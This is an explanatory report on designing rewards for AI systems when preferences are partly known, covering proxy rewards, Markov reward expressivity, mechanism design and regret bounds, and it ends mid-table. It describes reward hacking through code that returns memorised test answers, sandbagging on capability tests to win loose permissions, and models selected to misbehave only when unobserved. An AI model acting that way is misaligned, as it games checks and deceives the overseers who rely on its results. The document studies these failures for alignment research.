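# Approximating intended AI behaviour through reward design when preferences are only partly known

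## What it means to implement a behaviour through reward

Reward design is the problem of choosing rewards so that an AI system behaves as its designer intends. The designer is the person or organisation that sets the reward and whose intentions define success. The problem belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives numerical scores for its actions, and shifts towards the actions that score well. A designer can also set limits, for instance by blocking a tool or capping a budget. Often no reward or limit produces exactly the intended behaviour, so the designer has to look for one that comes close. The designer may also be unable to say in full what they want, and unable to see what the AI tends to favour.

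Suppose a software company wants to train a coding assistant to write programs that work, that other programmers can maintain, and that do what the customer had in mind. These qualities are hard to score automatically, so the company rewards the assistant whenever its code passes a set of automated tests. Code that passes usually works, but the assistant can also pass by writing a program that recognises the test inputs, returns the expected answers and fails on everything else. The test score is a proxy reward, which is the reward actually used in place of the true objective. The true objective is what the designer prefers among the possible outcomes. Reward hacking means scoring highly on the proxy while doing badly by the true objective.

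### Policy, reward and return

A policy is a rule that determines how the AI acts in each situation. For the coding assistant, a situation includes the customer's request, the current files and the latest test results, and an action might be an edit or a command. A policy can be random, giving each action a probability. The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, describes the interaction as a loop. At each step, the system receives a description of the current state and picks an action. One step later, it receives the next state and a reward, which is a single number.

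The return is the total reward from some moment onwards. If a task ends at step T, the return after step t is

G(t) = R(t+1) + R(t+2) + … + R(T).

The best policy is the one with the highest expected return, which may not be the one with the highest immediate reward. The best policy can include an edit that breaks three tests now if the edit lets every test pass an hour later.

Discounting makes later rewards count for less. The designer picks a discount factor between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by that factor raised to the power t. At a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away contributes about 0.35. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, uses the same factor for a corridor of three cells, where entering the last cell earns a reward of 1. Each attempt to step forward succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves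 the walker in place. From the middle cell, the expected discounted return V satisfies V = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, because a failed attempt leaves the walker in the same cell one step later. This gives V ≈ 0.976. From the first cell, the value is about 0.857.

The discount factor shapes behaviour as much as the rewards do. At a factor of zero, only the next reward counts, so the assistant places no value on reorganising the code if the reward comes twenty steps later. Such short-sightedness may have safety benefits. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists as an open question how a very low or zero discount factor would change the trade-off between usefulness and the tendency to seek power.

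*Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises designers to reward what they want achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program should earn reward only for winning. If it also earned reward for capturing pieces, it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. This advice is sound for chess because a computer can detect a win. The coding company has no such event to reward, so tests are its closest substitute. The chapter also assumes that the agent cannot change at will how its reward is calculated, which is false for an assistant with permission to edit the test files.

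### Exact and approximate implementation

The word "implement" comes from economics. In implementation theory and the closely related field of mechanism design, economists start with a desired outcome and look for rules that would lead self-interested people to it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists mechanism design as the multi-agent counterpart of single-agent reward design.

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) sets out the standard form of the problem. Agents differ in type, which the designer cannot observe. A social choice function f gives the outcome f(t) that the designer wants when the agent's type is t. The designer cannot simply ask the agent its type, because the agent may get a better outcome by answering falsely. A set of rules implements f if, for every type t, the agent's best strategy leads to f(t).

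*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a small example of how promised payments can implement a behaviour. Two agents each choose between a fast machine and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast machine gets 6, and one alone on the slow machine gets 4. If both choose the same machine, each gets half of that machine's payoff. An outside party wants them to choose different machines but cannot change the rules or force either agent. It promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both pick the fast machine, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both pick the slow one. The fast machine is now better for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does, and the slow machine is better for agent 2 whatever agent 1 does. The agents therefore choose different machines, and the outside party pays nothing.

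The outside party needs to see which machines the agents chose, and the agents need to trust its promises. Given that, large enough payments can bring about any outcome, so Monderer and Tennenholtz ask how much the outside party must pay. For AI systems, this cost mostly doesn't matter. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), which applies the economists' methods to AI agents, points out that raising an AI's reward need not cost any money. Observation is a tighter limit than money, because a reward can respond only to what the evaluator can measure.

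In this framework, an AI's type covers everything about it that the designer cannot see and that affects its behaviour: its preferences, the actions it can take, and its information about the world. The AI first makes a report, which can be any behaviour that the designer's later decisions depend on, such as its score on a capability test. It then acts. A scheme is incentive compatible if the AI does best by reporting truthfully and then acting as recommended. Checking truthful reporting and compliance separately would miss some failures, such as an AI that underperforms on the test, receives loose permissions because it looks harmless, and then uses the abilities it concealed. A prohibited action is modelled as one with a reward of minus infinity.

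Exact implementation means a reward under which the intended policy is the AI's best choice, but this definition has to account for ties. If an AI cares only about reward and receives the same reward whatever it does, the intended policy is a best choice, but so is every other policy, and the designer has achieved nothing. Economists call it partial implementation when the intended behaviour is one of the best choices, and full implementation when every best choice leads to it. Bergemann and colleagues work with partial implementation and leave full implementation to future research. Monderer and Tennenholtz set a stricter requirement, that every choice a minimally rational agent might make falls within the desired set.

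Approximate implementation allows a shortfall of a stated size. Write J(π) for the expected value of a policy π by the true objective, π* for the intended policy, and π(r) for the AI's best choice under reward r. The reward r implements π* to within ε if

J(π*) − J(π(r)) ≤ ε.

When the intended policy is also the best one available, the left-hand side is the regret of π(r), which is how much worse π(r) does than the best available policy by the true objective. The inequality compares policies by what they achieve for the designer. A reward formula can closely resemble the true objective and still have a best policy with high regret, as with the chess program that hunts for pieces.

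### What the designer wants and what the AI favours

Bergemann and colleagues define the AI's payoff as the sum of its own preferences over actions and the designer's reward, and they judge the result by a separate function, the human's payoff. The designer chooses only the reward. The AI's preferences or the human's payoff may be unknown, and not knowing just one of them can be enough to make the coding assistant fail.

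Suppose first that the company understands its assistant perfectly and knows that the assistant's choices favour only passing tests, but nobody at the company can write down what makes a good program. Their tests for a booking system cover the cases they thought of, but not a customer who books across a change of time zone. The assistant writes a system that passes every test and fails that customer. The company needed a fuller account of the true objective, and more knowledge of the assistant would not have helped.

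Now suppose the company can state its objective completely, which is that each repair should change exactly as much code as the fault requires. However, the assistant's earlier training has left it with a tendency to rewrite more than it needs to, and the company does not know this. The company sets a reward that would suit an assistant without the tendency, and the repairs are consistently too large. Asking customers and managers what they want would not help. If the company had known how strong the tendency was, it could have set a reward to offset it.

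In this report, an AI's preferences are its stable and coherent choices, whatever produces them. Bergemann and colleagues offer this as one reading of the term, and it implies nothing about an inner life. They add that the choices can depend on the prompt, so a preference measured under one set of instructions may not carry over to another. They also explain that a designer might not know these preferences because a model first learns to predict text and further training then changes it in complicated ways, which makes it hard to tell from either stage what the final model will tend to choose.

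The economic picture fits AI imperfectly in one respect. An employer who offers a bonus normally takes the worker's tastes as given, but reinforcement learning can modify an AI's preferences in response to what it has done, as UK AISI notes. A reward given in training can therefore change what the AI favours as well as give it a reason to act. This does not settle whether the trained system will pursue that reward at all.

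### A model with a single bias

A model used by Bergemann and colleagues reduces the second problem to one number. The state of the world, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The AI observes θ and chooses an action a, which can be any real number. The designer wants the action to equal the state and suffers a loss of (a − θ)². The AI's own payoff is −(a − θ − b)², so its favourite action is θ + b, which exceeds the designer's by a fixed amount b, called the bias. For the coding assistant, θ could be the amount of code that must be changed to fix a fault, and b the excess that the assistant tends to add.

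If the designer leaves the AI free, it chooses θ + b in every state, and the loss is always b².

The alternative is to do without the AI and take the same action every time. A fixed action c has an average loss of (c − 1/2)² + 1/12, so the best choice is c = 1/2, and what remains is the average squared distance between 1/2 and a random point in the interval:

∫₀¹ (1/2 − θ)² dθ = 1/12 ≈ 0.083.

A reward or limit is worth having only if its loss is smaller than both of these. The two losses are equal when b = √(1/12), or about 0.29. Below that bias, the AI's knowledge of the state reduces the loss by more than its bias increases it. At b = 0.1 the free AI's loss is 0.01, roughly an eighth of the loss from the fixed action, while at b = 0.4 it is 0.16, nearly twice the loss from the fixed action. The ideal policy, a = θ, has no loss, so loss and regret are the same in this model. A designer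 who accepts a regret of 0.01 therefore doesn't need a reward or limit for any AI with a bias of 0.1 or less.

The model is oversimplified, as Bergemann and colleagues say. A real assistant's excess would vary from task to task, and a squared loss does not treat catastrophes as a special case. But the model does reflect that the right action depends on circumstances and that larger errors are disproportionately worse.

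The original model also assumes that the designer knows the target. Suppose instead that the designer mistakenly states the target as θ + e, where e is an error term added here, and that the AI's preferred action is the stated target plus b. The action is then θ + e + b, and the loss is (e + b)². Someone who sees the AI overshoot by 0.2 cannot tell from that alone whether the instructions were wrong, the AI was biased, or both. If e = 0.2 and b = −0.2, the two cancel and the behaviour looks perfect, but the loss rises from zero to 0.04 if the designer switches to an unbiased AI.

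The designer first finds out whether any reward makes the intended policy the AI's best choice. If one does, there is nothing to approximate. If none does, the designer has to decide how much loss to accept. They then need evidence about the true objective. That evidence will be incomplete, so the proxy reward they build from it will contain errors, and they have to keep those errors from dominating the AI's behaviour when it optimises hard. Even if all of this succeeds, they still have to account for the AI's own preferences, using rewards and limits that work across the range of biases it might have. A second AI may help by observing or correcting the first. Testing comes last, and if the result is bad, the designer has to find out whether they misjudged the true objective or the AI's preferences.

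## Checking whether any reward produces exactly the intended behaviour

A reward that produces exactly the intended behaviour is easy to find if the designer can list the intended action for every situation the AI will meet. The designer can then give a penalty of 1 for any other action. An AI that only maximises reward does best by following the list, since this avoids every penalty. If the AI is also biased towards certain actions, the designer can raise the penalty until it outweighs the bias.

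This recipe has strict requirements. The intended behaviour must be a list with one action per situation, not a pattern that several different lists would satisfy. The list cannot depend on facts about the AI that the designer cannot see. The designer must observe both the situation and the action, and somebody must write the list. Any of these requirements can fail, but most can be checked in advance.

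### Behaviour that no step-by-step reward can express

In standard reinforcement learning, the reward for a step depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. Researchers call such a reward Markov.

Suppose the coding company wants its assistant to format two files the same way. It does not mind whether the assistant indents with tabs or with spaces, so long as it does not mix them. The assistant always edits file 1 and then file 2, whatever it does in either. Write r₁(T) and r₁(S) for the rewards for tabs and spaces in file 1, and r₂(T) and r₂(S) for the same choices in file 2. Between them, the two consistent policies earn

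[r₁(T) + r₂(T)] + [r₁(S) + r₂(S)],

and the two mixed policies earn

[r₁(T) + r₂(S)] + [r₁(S) + r₂(T)].

The same four terms appear in both lines, so the sums are equal. If each consistent policy earned more than each mixed one, the first sum would be larger, so no choice of the four rewards can favour consistency. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks the file 2 rewards by the same factor in both lines.

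The company could reward tabs in both files. This would make the assistant consistent, but it would also remove a choice the company meant to leave open, and the assistant may know that a particular customer's code already uses spaces.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied how far this problem extends. They separate the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it, and they consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, which are the sequences of states and actions that the AI might produce. A ranking of trajectories can express a wish such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that, reach the halfway point within twenty". For each kind, they prove that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward that conveys them. One example is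 a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another is the tabs case in reverse, where the acceptable policies take different actions in the two states.

The answer can depend on how strictly the designer treats the acceptable policies. Suppose the company rules out only spaces in both files and accepts the other three policies. If those three must all receive the same reward, no reward works, because the equal sums mean the fourth must receive that amount too. If each of the three only has to receive more than the fourth, the company can give slightly less reward for spaces in each file. The demand for consistency cannot be met under either standard.

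Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a suitable reward or shows that there is none. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights are how often the policy is expected to visit each state, after discounting. For a set of acceptable policies, the procedure has four steps:

1. Calculate the expected visits for every acceptable policy.
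2. Do the same for each neighbouring policy, meaning one that differs from an acceptable policy by a single action in a single state.
3. Require all the acceptable policies to have equal value, and require that value to exceed every neighbour's by a margin ε.
4. Search for the rewards that make ε as large as possible.

If the largest margin is positive, any reward that achieves it produces exactly the intended behaviour; otherwise, no Markov reward does. In the tabs case, the neighbours are the two mixed policies. Each must fall short of the common value by at least ε, so their values must sum to at least 2ε less than twice the common value. But they sum to exactly twice the common value, so the largest possible margin is zero.

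The last step is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, in time polynomial in the problem's size. That speed depends on letting rewards take any numerical value. Abel and colleagues show that a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly, if rewards must come from a fixed finite list, such as pass and fail.

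One experiment measured how common the failures are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no exact reward. More sets had one under the relaxed standard than under the strict one, and fewer did as the acceptable policies grew less alike. These results show that the failures are not confined to specially built puzzles, but random tasks in tiny environments are weak evidence of how often a real designer's wishes would fail.

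A second experiment compared a purpose-built reward with an ordinary one. The agent had to cross a small grid to a flag without entering a fire, and 35% of its moves slipped sideways. Under the acceptable policies, which were very cautious, an agent beside the fire aimed in a safe direction and relied on slips to make progress. The agent learned one of these policies exactly under the purpose-built reward, but learned a slightly different policy under the usual reward of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire. A reward that looks natural for a task can therefore have a best policy that the designer did not intend, even when another reward would produce exactly the intended behaviour.

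The procedure needs a complete description of the environment. Abel and colleagues show that a task can have an exact reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Expected visits differ between environments, so rewards that balance in one may not balance in another. If the designer can list the possible environments, the procedure can look for one reward that covers them all, but a company that deploys its assistant to customers it has never met does not have such a list.

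### When memory repairs the reward

The tabs problem disappears if the reward for file 2 can depend on what the assistant did in file 1. The company gives a reward of 1 when the two files match and 0 otherwise, so both consistent policies beat both mixed ones. In practice, the designer adds the earlier choice to the state, which makes the reward Markov again. For the robot on the grid, the designer only has to add its last direction.

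Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when a repair of this kind is available. They describe a goal as a preference between histories, or between gambles over histories, and they start from four conditions that the economists von Neumann and Morgenstern placed on rational preference:

- Completeness: the designer can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good.
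- Transitivity: the comparisons do not run in circles.
- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: for any three outcomes ranked from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

These conditions guarantee a utility u that assigns a number to every history, such that expected utility agrees with the preferences. The designer can then set the reward for each new event to the change in utility, u(history with the event) − u(history without it). This always works because the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. However, it may require remembering everything that has happened perfectly.

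A fifth condition determines whether the reward can work without memory of earlier events. Adding the same event to the start of two histories must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on the event. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward exists exactly when the preferences meet all five conditions, provided that the discount factor can also vary from event to event. The tabs case violates the fifth condition. The company prefers tabs in file 2 if file 1 uses tabs, and spaces if file 1 uses spaces. Changing the first event therefore reverses the preference, which multiplying by a factor from 0 to 1 cannot do.

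Memory cannot help with a goal that breaks one of the original four conditions. Suppose the company wants as many repairs as possible, provided that the average safety margin does not fall below zero. Policy A makes 1 repair a day with a margin of 0. Policy B makes 3 with a margin of −1, so the company prefers A. Policy C makes no repairs and has a margin of +1. If C replaces A on half the days, the mixture averages 0.5 repairs and a margin of 0.5. If C replaces B on half the days, the mixture averages 1.5 repairs and a margin of 0, which the company allows. The company therefore prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence. Expected reward cannot produce this reversal, because mixing the same share of C into both policies does not change which one has the higher expected reward. Bowling and colleagues find the same reversal in a small environment with two actions. A designer with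 such a goal has to impose the safety margin as a separate limit.

Another option is to keep several scores separate. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that any set of deterministic policies can be picked out by some multidimensional reward, meaning a list of separate scores. In the tabs case, each file could count as 1 if it uses tabs and 0 if it doesn't. One score could then be file 1's value minus file 2's, and the other could be the reverse. Only the consistent policies keep both scores at zero or above. The AI then has to meet several thresholds instead of maximising one number, and Bowling and colleagues note that the extra expressiveness comes from giving up at least one of the five conditions.

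Adding memory or extra scores does not let a reward specify behaviour in situations that never occur. Abel and colleagues give the example of two policies that differ only in a state the agent never visits. Every reward values them equally because they produce identical histories. Bowling and colleagues do not count this as a defect of reward, because in their framework a preference between policies has to rest on a difference in what happens. That is reasonable if the environment is the whole world in which the AI will act, but less reassuring if it is only the training environment. A company that wants its assistant to refuse an order to delete a customer's database has to include such an order in training, because no reward can help if the order is never given.

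### When one AI can pass for another

Now suppose that the right action depends on the AI itself. The coding company's assistant is either bold or cautious, and the company cannot tell which. A bold assistant gets 1 more unit of payoff from taking a shortcut and releasing its code at once than from running a slow set of checks first. A cautious assistant gets 1 more unit from running the checks. The company wants each type to do the opposite of what it prefers, because the bold assistant writes careless code and the cautious assistant's code is already sound.

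Let p be the reward for checking minus the reward for taking the shortcut. The bold assistant checks only if p is at least 1, and the cautious one takes the shortcut only if p is at most −1, so no single reward produces both behaviours.

The company could ask the assistant for its type and set the reward accordingly. An assistant that reports being bold is allowed only to check, and receives c_B. One that reports being cautious is allowed only to take the shortcut, and receives c_C. The bold assistant tells the truth only if c_B ≥ 1 + c_C, and the cautious one only if c_C ≥ 1 + c_B. Adding the inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2, so this approach fails too, because no choice of c_B and c_C makes both types tell the truth.

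The designer need not search through elaborate schemes, perhaps with interviews, tests and a probation period, to find out whether one produces the intended behaviour. This follows from the revelation principle, which Bergemann and colleagues prove for AI agents in a September 2026 paper that they call preliminary. Take any scheme with a round of communication followed by action, and suppose each type of AI responds in the way that is best for it. The designer can replace this with a direct scheme, in which the AI reports its type and the designer works out how that type would have responded and recommends the resulting action. An AI that lies about its type is copying another type's responses. It could already have done so in the original scheme and had no reason to, so it has no reason to lie in the direct one. The direct scheme therefore achieves everything the original did, with truthful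 reports. If no direct scheme produces the intended behaviour, no scheme of this kind does.

Bergemann and colleagues argue that selection can make an AI act as if it chose its test results with later rewards in mind, even if it does no planning, so assuming such behaviour is less far-fetched than it may seem. If developers retrain the models they catch misbehaving and keep the rest, they will tend to end up with models that misbehave only when nobody is looking.

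The contradiction for the bold and cautious assistants is a case of a general test. Arrange some types in a loop, and ask what each type would lose by taking the action meant for the next one. For the simplest setting, where each type receives one prescribed action a and values it at U, the condition on every loop of K types is

[U₁(a₁) − U₁(a₂)] + [U₂(a₂) − U₂(a₃)] + … + [U_K(a_K) − U_K(a₁)] ≥ 0.

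Rewards do not appear in the condition because they cancel. Any reward the designer adds to one report also makes that report more attractive to the type that might imitate it. If every loop passes, suitable rewards exist. Rochet proved this version in 1987. For the two assistants, each bracket is −1, so the total is −2 and the policy fails.

Bergemann and colleagues extend the condition to AIs that also learn something about the world before they act. Passing two tests is then necessary, and it is also sufficient when the reward does not depend on the state. The first test applies the loop condition within a single type, across the different things an AI of that type might learn. The second applies it across types, and allows for an AI that lies about its type and then picks whichever permitted action suits it best.

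The model of the biased assistant from the previous section illustrates the test within a type. Suppose the assistant is known to favour changing 0.1 more code than a fault requires, and the company wants changes of 0.2 for a small fault and 0.6 for a large one. By its own preferences, the assistant would lose 0.08 by making the large change for the small fault, and 0.24 by making the small change for the large fault. The total is positive, so a suitable reward exists, even though the company never sees the size of the fault. A penalty of 0.2 per unit of code changed is enough to lower both choices to the intended amounts. If the company instead wanted the small change for the large fault and the large change for the small fault, the total would be −0.32. No reward based on the change alone would then work, because it could not make this assistant change less code for a larger fault.

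For a given policy and a finite list of types, a linear programme can run both tests in polynomial time. Finding the best policy among those that pass is harder in general.

### Lotteries, signals and tests of ability

If exact success is out of reach for the two assistants, the company may try choosing at random. Let x be the probability that an assistant reporting itself bold has to check, and y the probability that one reporting itself cautious has to take the shortcut. A bold assistant gets its preferred shortcut with probability 1 − x if it tells the truth and y if it lies. A cautious one gets its preferred checks with probability 1 − y if it tells the truth and x if it lies. Truthfulness then requires

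(1 − x) + c_B ≥ y + c_C and (1 − y) + c_C ≥ x + c_B.

Adding these gives x + y ≤ 1. When the types are equally likely, the average success rate is (x + y)/2, so it cannot exceed 1/2. The company could match that limit without asking any questions, by making every assistant check.

Evidence about the assistant's type raises the limit on the company's success rate. Suppose an inspection of the assistant's past work identifies its type correctly with probability q > 1/2, and the assistant knows the result before it reports. The constraint x + y ≤ 1 applies separately after each result, so the company does best by relying on the result, which gives it a success rate of q.

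If the assistant has to report before anyone reveals the result, the company can base part of its reward on whether the inspection agrees with the report. Suppose q = 0.8, and the assistant gains 1 if they agree and loses 4 if they disagree. A truthful assistant expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. A lying one expects 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 4 = −3, which outweighs the 1 unit it gains from its preferred action. Both types therefore tell the truth, and the company succeeds every time. Even a weak signal works if the reward and penalty are large enough, but at q = 0.51 each has to be about 25 units. The assistant also has to understand the odds and care about expected reward. Bergemann and colleagues use a similar scheme with several AIs, where the other AIs' reports replace the inspection.

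A test of ability can remove the problem, because an AI can deliberately fail a test but cannot pass one that is beyond it. Suppose only the bold assistant can solve a hard problem. The cautious assistant can then no longer pass for bold, which removes its constraint and breaks the loop. The company sets the reward for solving the problem and then checking 2 units higher than the reward for taking the shortcut. The bold assistant gets 2 for showing its ability and checking, and 1 for hiding its ability and taking the shortcut, so it checks.

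### What the evaluator can measure

Everything so far assumes that the designer can see which action the AI took. Bergemann and colleagues classify reward schemes by how precisely an evaluator can measure the action and the state of the world. The table shows what each combination allows when the reward can be any size.

| | State not measured | State measured roughly | State measured exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
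| **Action not measured** | Rewards achieve nothing | Rewards can draw out the AI's beliefs, as far as the rough measure can check them | Rewards can draw out the AI's beliefs about the state, but not its preferences or abilities |
| **Action measured roughly** | Rewards separate only those actions that measure differently | Rewards respond to measured performance | Rough action rewards can vary with the state |
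| **Action measured exactly** | One reward per action, the same in every state | Exact action rewards, adjusted to a noisy reading of the state | A reward for every action in every state, enough for the best outcome |

The bottom-right cell guarantees success because, in their framework, the human's payoff depends only on the action and the state. That guarantee would not cover the bold and cautious assistants, since the company wants different actions from them in the same state. The evaluator would also have to measure the assistant's type.

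A designer can find cases where no reward produces the intended behaviour by looking for other behaviours that the evaluator cannot tell apart from it. If two actions produce the same measurement, any reward adds the same amount to both, so the AI's own preference decides between them. For example, code that solves the customer's problem and code that returns memorised answers can both pass every test. If the AI favours the memorised answers even slightly, no reward based on those tests, however large, will produce the real solution. Running the code on fresh inputs helps because the two programs then give different measurements. Forbidding memorised answers helps only if something detects or blocks them.

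A reward based on an imprecise measurement can still produce exactly the intended behaviour. The penalty on the amount of code changed corrected the biased assistant exactly, although the company had no measure of the fault. The result depends on whether the measurement groups together cases that the AI would handle wrongly if left to its own preferences.

Economists have found that rewarding a partial measure of what is wanted can make behaviour worse. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this work to AI. In an example it takes from Holmström and Milgrom, a school that pays teachers by test scores draws effort away from creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may be better. In another example, a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend repairs that customers do not need.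 Similarly, it is easy to reward a self-driving car for speed but hard to reward it for making room for other drivers. The designer may therefore get better behaviour by weakening the reward for speed, and should sometimes leave a measurable goal out of the reward entirely.

### The cost of writing everything down

The bottom-right cell of the table corresponds to what economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Economists and lawyers have long held that people can rarely write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list the reasons and draw parallels to reward design. The parties fail to imagine some circumstances and decide that others are not worth the effort of covering. Some facts are impossible to describe clearly or prove to a court, much as some rewards are impossible to train on with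 existing methods. The parties may also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later.

Even a simple contract has gaps. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. OpenAI left a similar gap when it rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game. The agent circled through targets that gave points and never finished the race.

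With this obstacle, unlike the others, an exact reward may well exist but be too long to write out. If thirty yes-or-no facts affect the right action, there are 2³⁰ possible situations, or about a billion. With ten available actions, a list giving the reward for each action in each situation has over ten billion entries. The procedure of Abel and colleagues doesn't solve this problem. It is fast relative to the number of states, but here that number is enormous, and the designer must still supply the acceptable policies. A short formula can sometimes replace the list, as rewarding a win does in chess, but only when the designer knows a formula that gives the right answer in cases they have not examined.

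People can work under incomplete contracts because law, custom and reputation add terms that nobody wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and later finds a vase in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for carrying boxes, it knocks the vase over, whereas a human worker paid only for carrying boxes would walk around it. Telling the robot to disturb as little as possible does not adequately replace the unwritten terms. If the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, breaking the vase may be right, unless the vase is sacred to the patients.

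Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat errors in the reward as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and they advise designers to plan for them. They conclude that an AI will need some way to consult norms outside its reward. This is more practical now than it was in 2018, because language models have since learned a great deal about such norms from human writing. However, a model that can predict what a considerate worker would do may still not favour doing it.

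### How much information removes an impossibility

After a negative result from one of these checks, the designer may want to know how much they would have to learn for the answer to change. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, develops a way to work this out for people who can pay one another, but does not discuss AI.

Two neighbouring landowners are choosing where to put a boundary. Each privately knows what every possible settlement is worth to them compared with leaving the dispute unresolved. A mediator wants rules that pick the settlement with the largest combined gain, leave neither owner worse off, use no outside money, and make honesty each owner's best strategy whatever the other does. Economists have known since the 1970s that no set of rules does all of this for every possible pair of valuations.

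Nakamura lets the mediator choose between several sets of rules using some outside information. For two owners, it is enough to know a number r such that the combined gain, if there is any, lies between r/2 and r. The mediator then arranges payments so that each owner ends up with the combined gain minus r/2. Each owner's result rises one for one with the combined gain, so neither has a reason to misstate their valuations. If r is 100 and the combined gain is 70, each owner ends up with 20, and the remaining 30 goes to neither of them.

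The range cannot be any wider. Suppose the mediator uses the rules for r = 100 when the combined gain is really 120. Each owner ends up with 70, or 140 in total, so somebody else has to supply the extra 20. If the gain is really 40, the formula would leave each owner with −10, so the rules leave the dispute unresolved and the owners lose a worthwhile settlement. With n parties, the range runs from (n − 1)r/n to r, so with r = 100, ten parties would need to know that the gain lies between 90 and 100. If money may not leave the group either, the mediator must know the combined gain exactly. Nakamura proves that enlarging the groups of cases in either scheme brings the impossibility back, which gives a way to compare the severity of the two impossibilities.

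These particular ranges come from the limits on money, which mostly do not apply to an AI's reward. The method still applies, though. It divides the possible preferences into the largest groups for which a single reward works. Suppose there are three possible assistants, one that prefers the shortcut by 1 unit, one that prefers it by 3, and one that prefers checking by 1. The company wants the first two to check and the third to take the shortcut. A reward of 4 for checking works for both of the bold assistants, so the company does not need to tell them apart. Any group that contains a bold assistant and the cautious one fails, for the reason already given. The company therefore has to find out which option its assistant prefers, but it needs only an upper limit on how strong that preference is.

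## Deciding how close is close enough

A designer who cannot specify the exact reward usually tries to write a proxy that resembles the true objective. In one favourable case, this resemblance guarantees good behaviour. In most others, the best policy under the proxy can be disastrous even if the proxy agrees with the true objective almost everywhere, because maximising the proxy leads the AI to situations where the two disagree.

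### When the rewards are close at every step

Suppose the proxy reward differs from the true reward by at most e for every action in every state. Write γ for the discount factor. An error of e counts in full on the first step, γe on the next, then γ²e, and so on. These errors add up to at most

e(1 + γ + γ² + …) = e/(1 − γ).

A policy's value under the proxy, Ĵ(π), therefore lies within e/(1 − γ) of its true value J(π). Now let π* be the best policy by the true objective and π̂ the best policy under the proxy. The regret of π̂ splits into three parts:

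J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

Each outer bracket is at most e/(1 − γ). The middle one is at most zero, because no policy scores higher than π̂ under the proxy. The regret is therefore at most 2e/(1 − γ).

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99, returns run from 0 to 100. With e = 0.01, the regret is at most 2 × 0.01/0.01 = 2. A coding assistant can lose this much when two styles of repair are truly worth 0.51 and 0.49 at every step but the proxy gives both 0.50. If it settles on the worse style, it loses 0.02 a step and 2 in total. Raising γ to 0.999 raises the bound to 20, but returns then run to 1,000, so the loss is still at most 2% of the range.

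The same derivation can allow for the AI's own preferences. If they add or subtract at most b at any step, the AI maximises something within e + b of the true reward, and the bound becomes 2(e + b)/(1 − γ). If training stops at a policy that falls short of the AI's best by some amount, the bound grows by that amount.

Closeness of this kind is sufficient but not necessary. If the assistant works indefinitely, adding 5 to the reward at every step makes the proxy numerically very wrong but leaves its best policy unchanged.

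### Why closeness on average is not enough

The designer would have to check the proxy in every situation to know that the error is at most e everywhere, and there are usually too many situations to list. In practice, the company can only compare test scores with expert judgement on a sample of the assistant's ordinary work, which gives an average error.

Suppose an honest repair earns 0.9 under both the proxy and the true reward, while code that returns memorised answers earns 1 under the proxy and 0 under the true reward. The assistant's ordinary policy produces such code on one step in a thousand, so the average error is 0.001, a tenth of the e used above. If the assistant instead maximises the proxy, it returns memorised answers at every step. Its proxy return is then 100 and its true return is 0, whereas honest repairs would have earned 90. If the error had been at most 0.001 everywhere,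 the regret could not have exceeded 0.2.

The company measured the errors along the path of its ordinary policy, but the derivation requires them to be small on average along the paths of π* and π̂. Optimisation made the rare mistake a thousand times as common, so its error counted a thousand times as much in the average. The company cannot sample from π̂ until training has produced it, which is one reason to limit how far optimisation can move from a base policy.

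### Proxies that can rank policies the wrong way round

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, propose a standard that ignores the size of the errors and looks only at how the two rewards rank policies. Two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

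A proxy reward and the true reward are hackable if some change of policy improves the proxy score and makes the true result worse. Otherwise they are unhackable. A change that leaves either score the same does not count.

One example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. One proxy rewards the robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and another rewards it only for cleaning the attic.

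| Rooms cleaned | True value | Proxy for attic and bedroom | Proxy for attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
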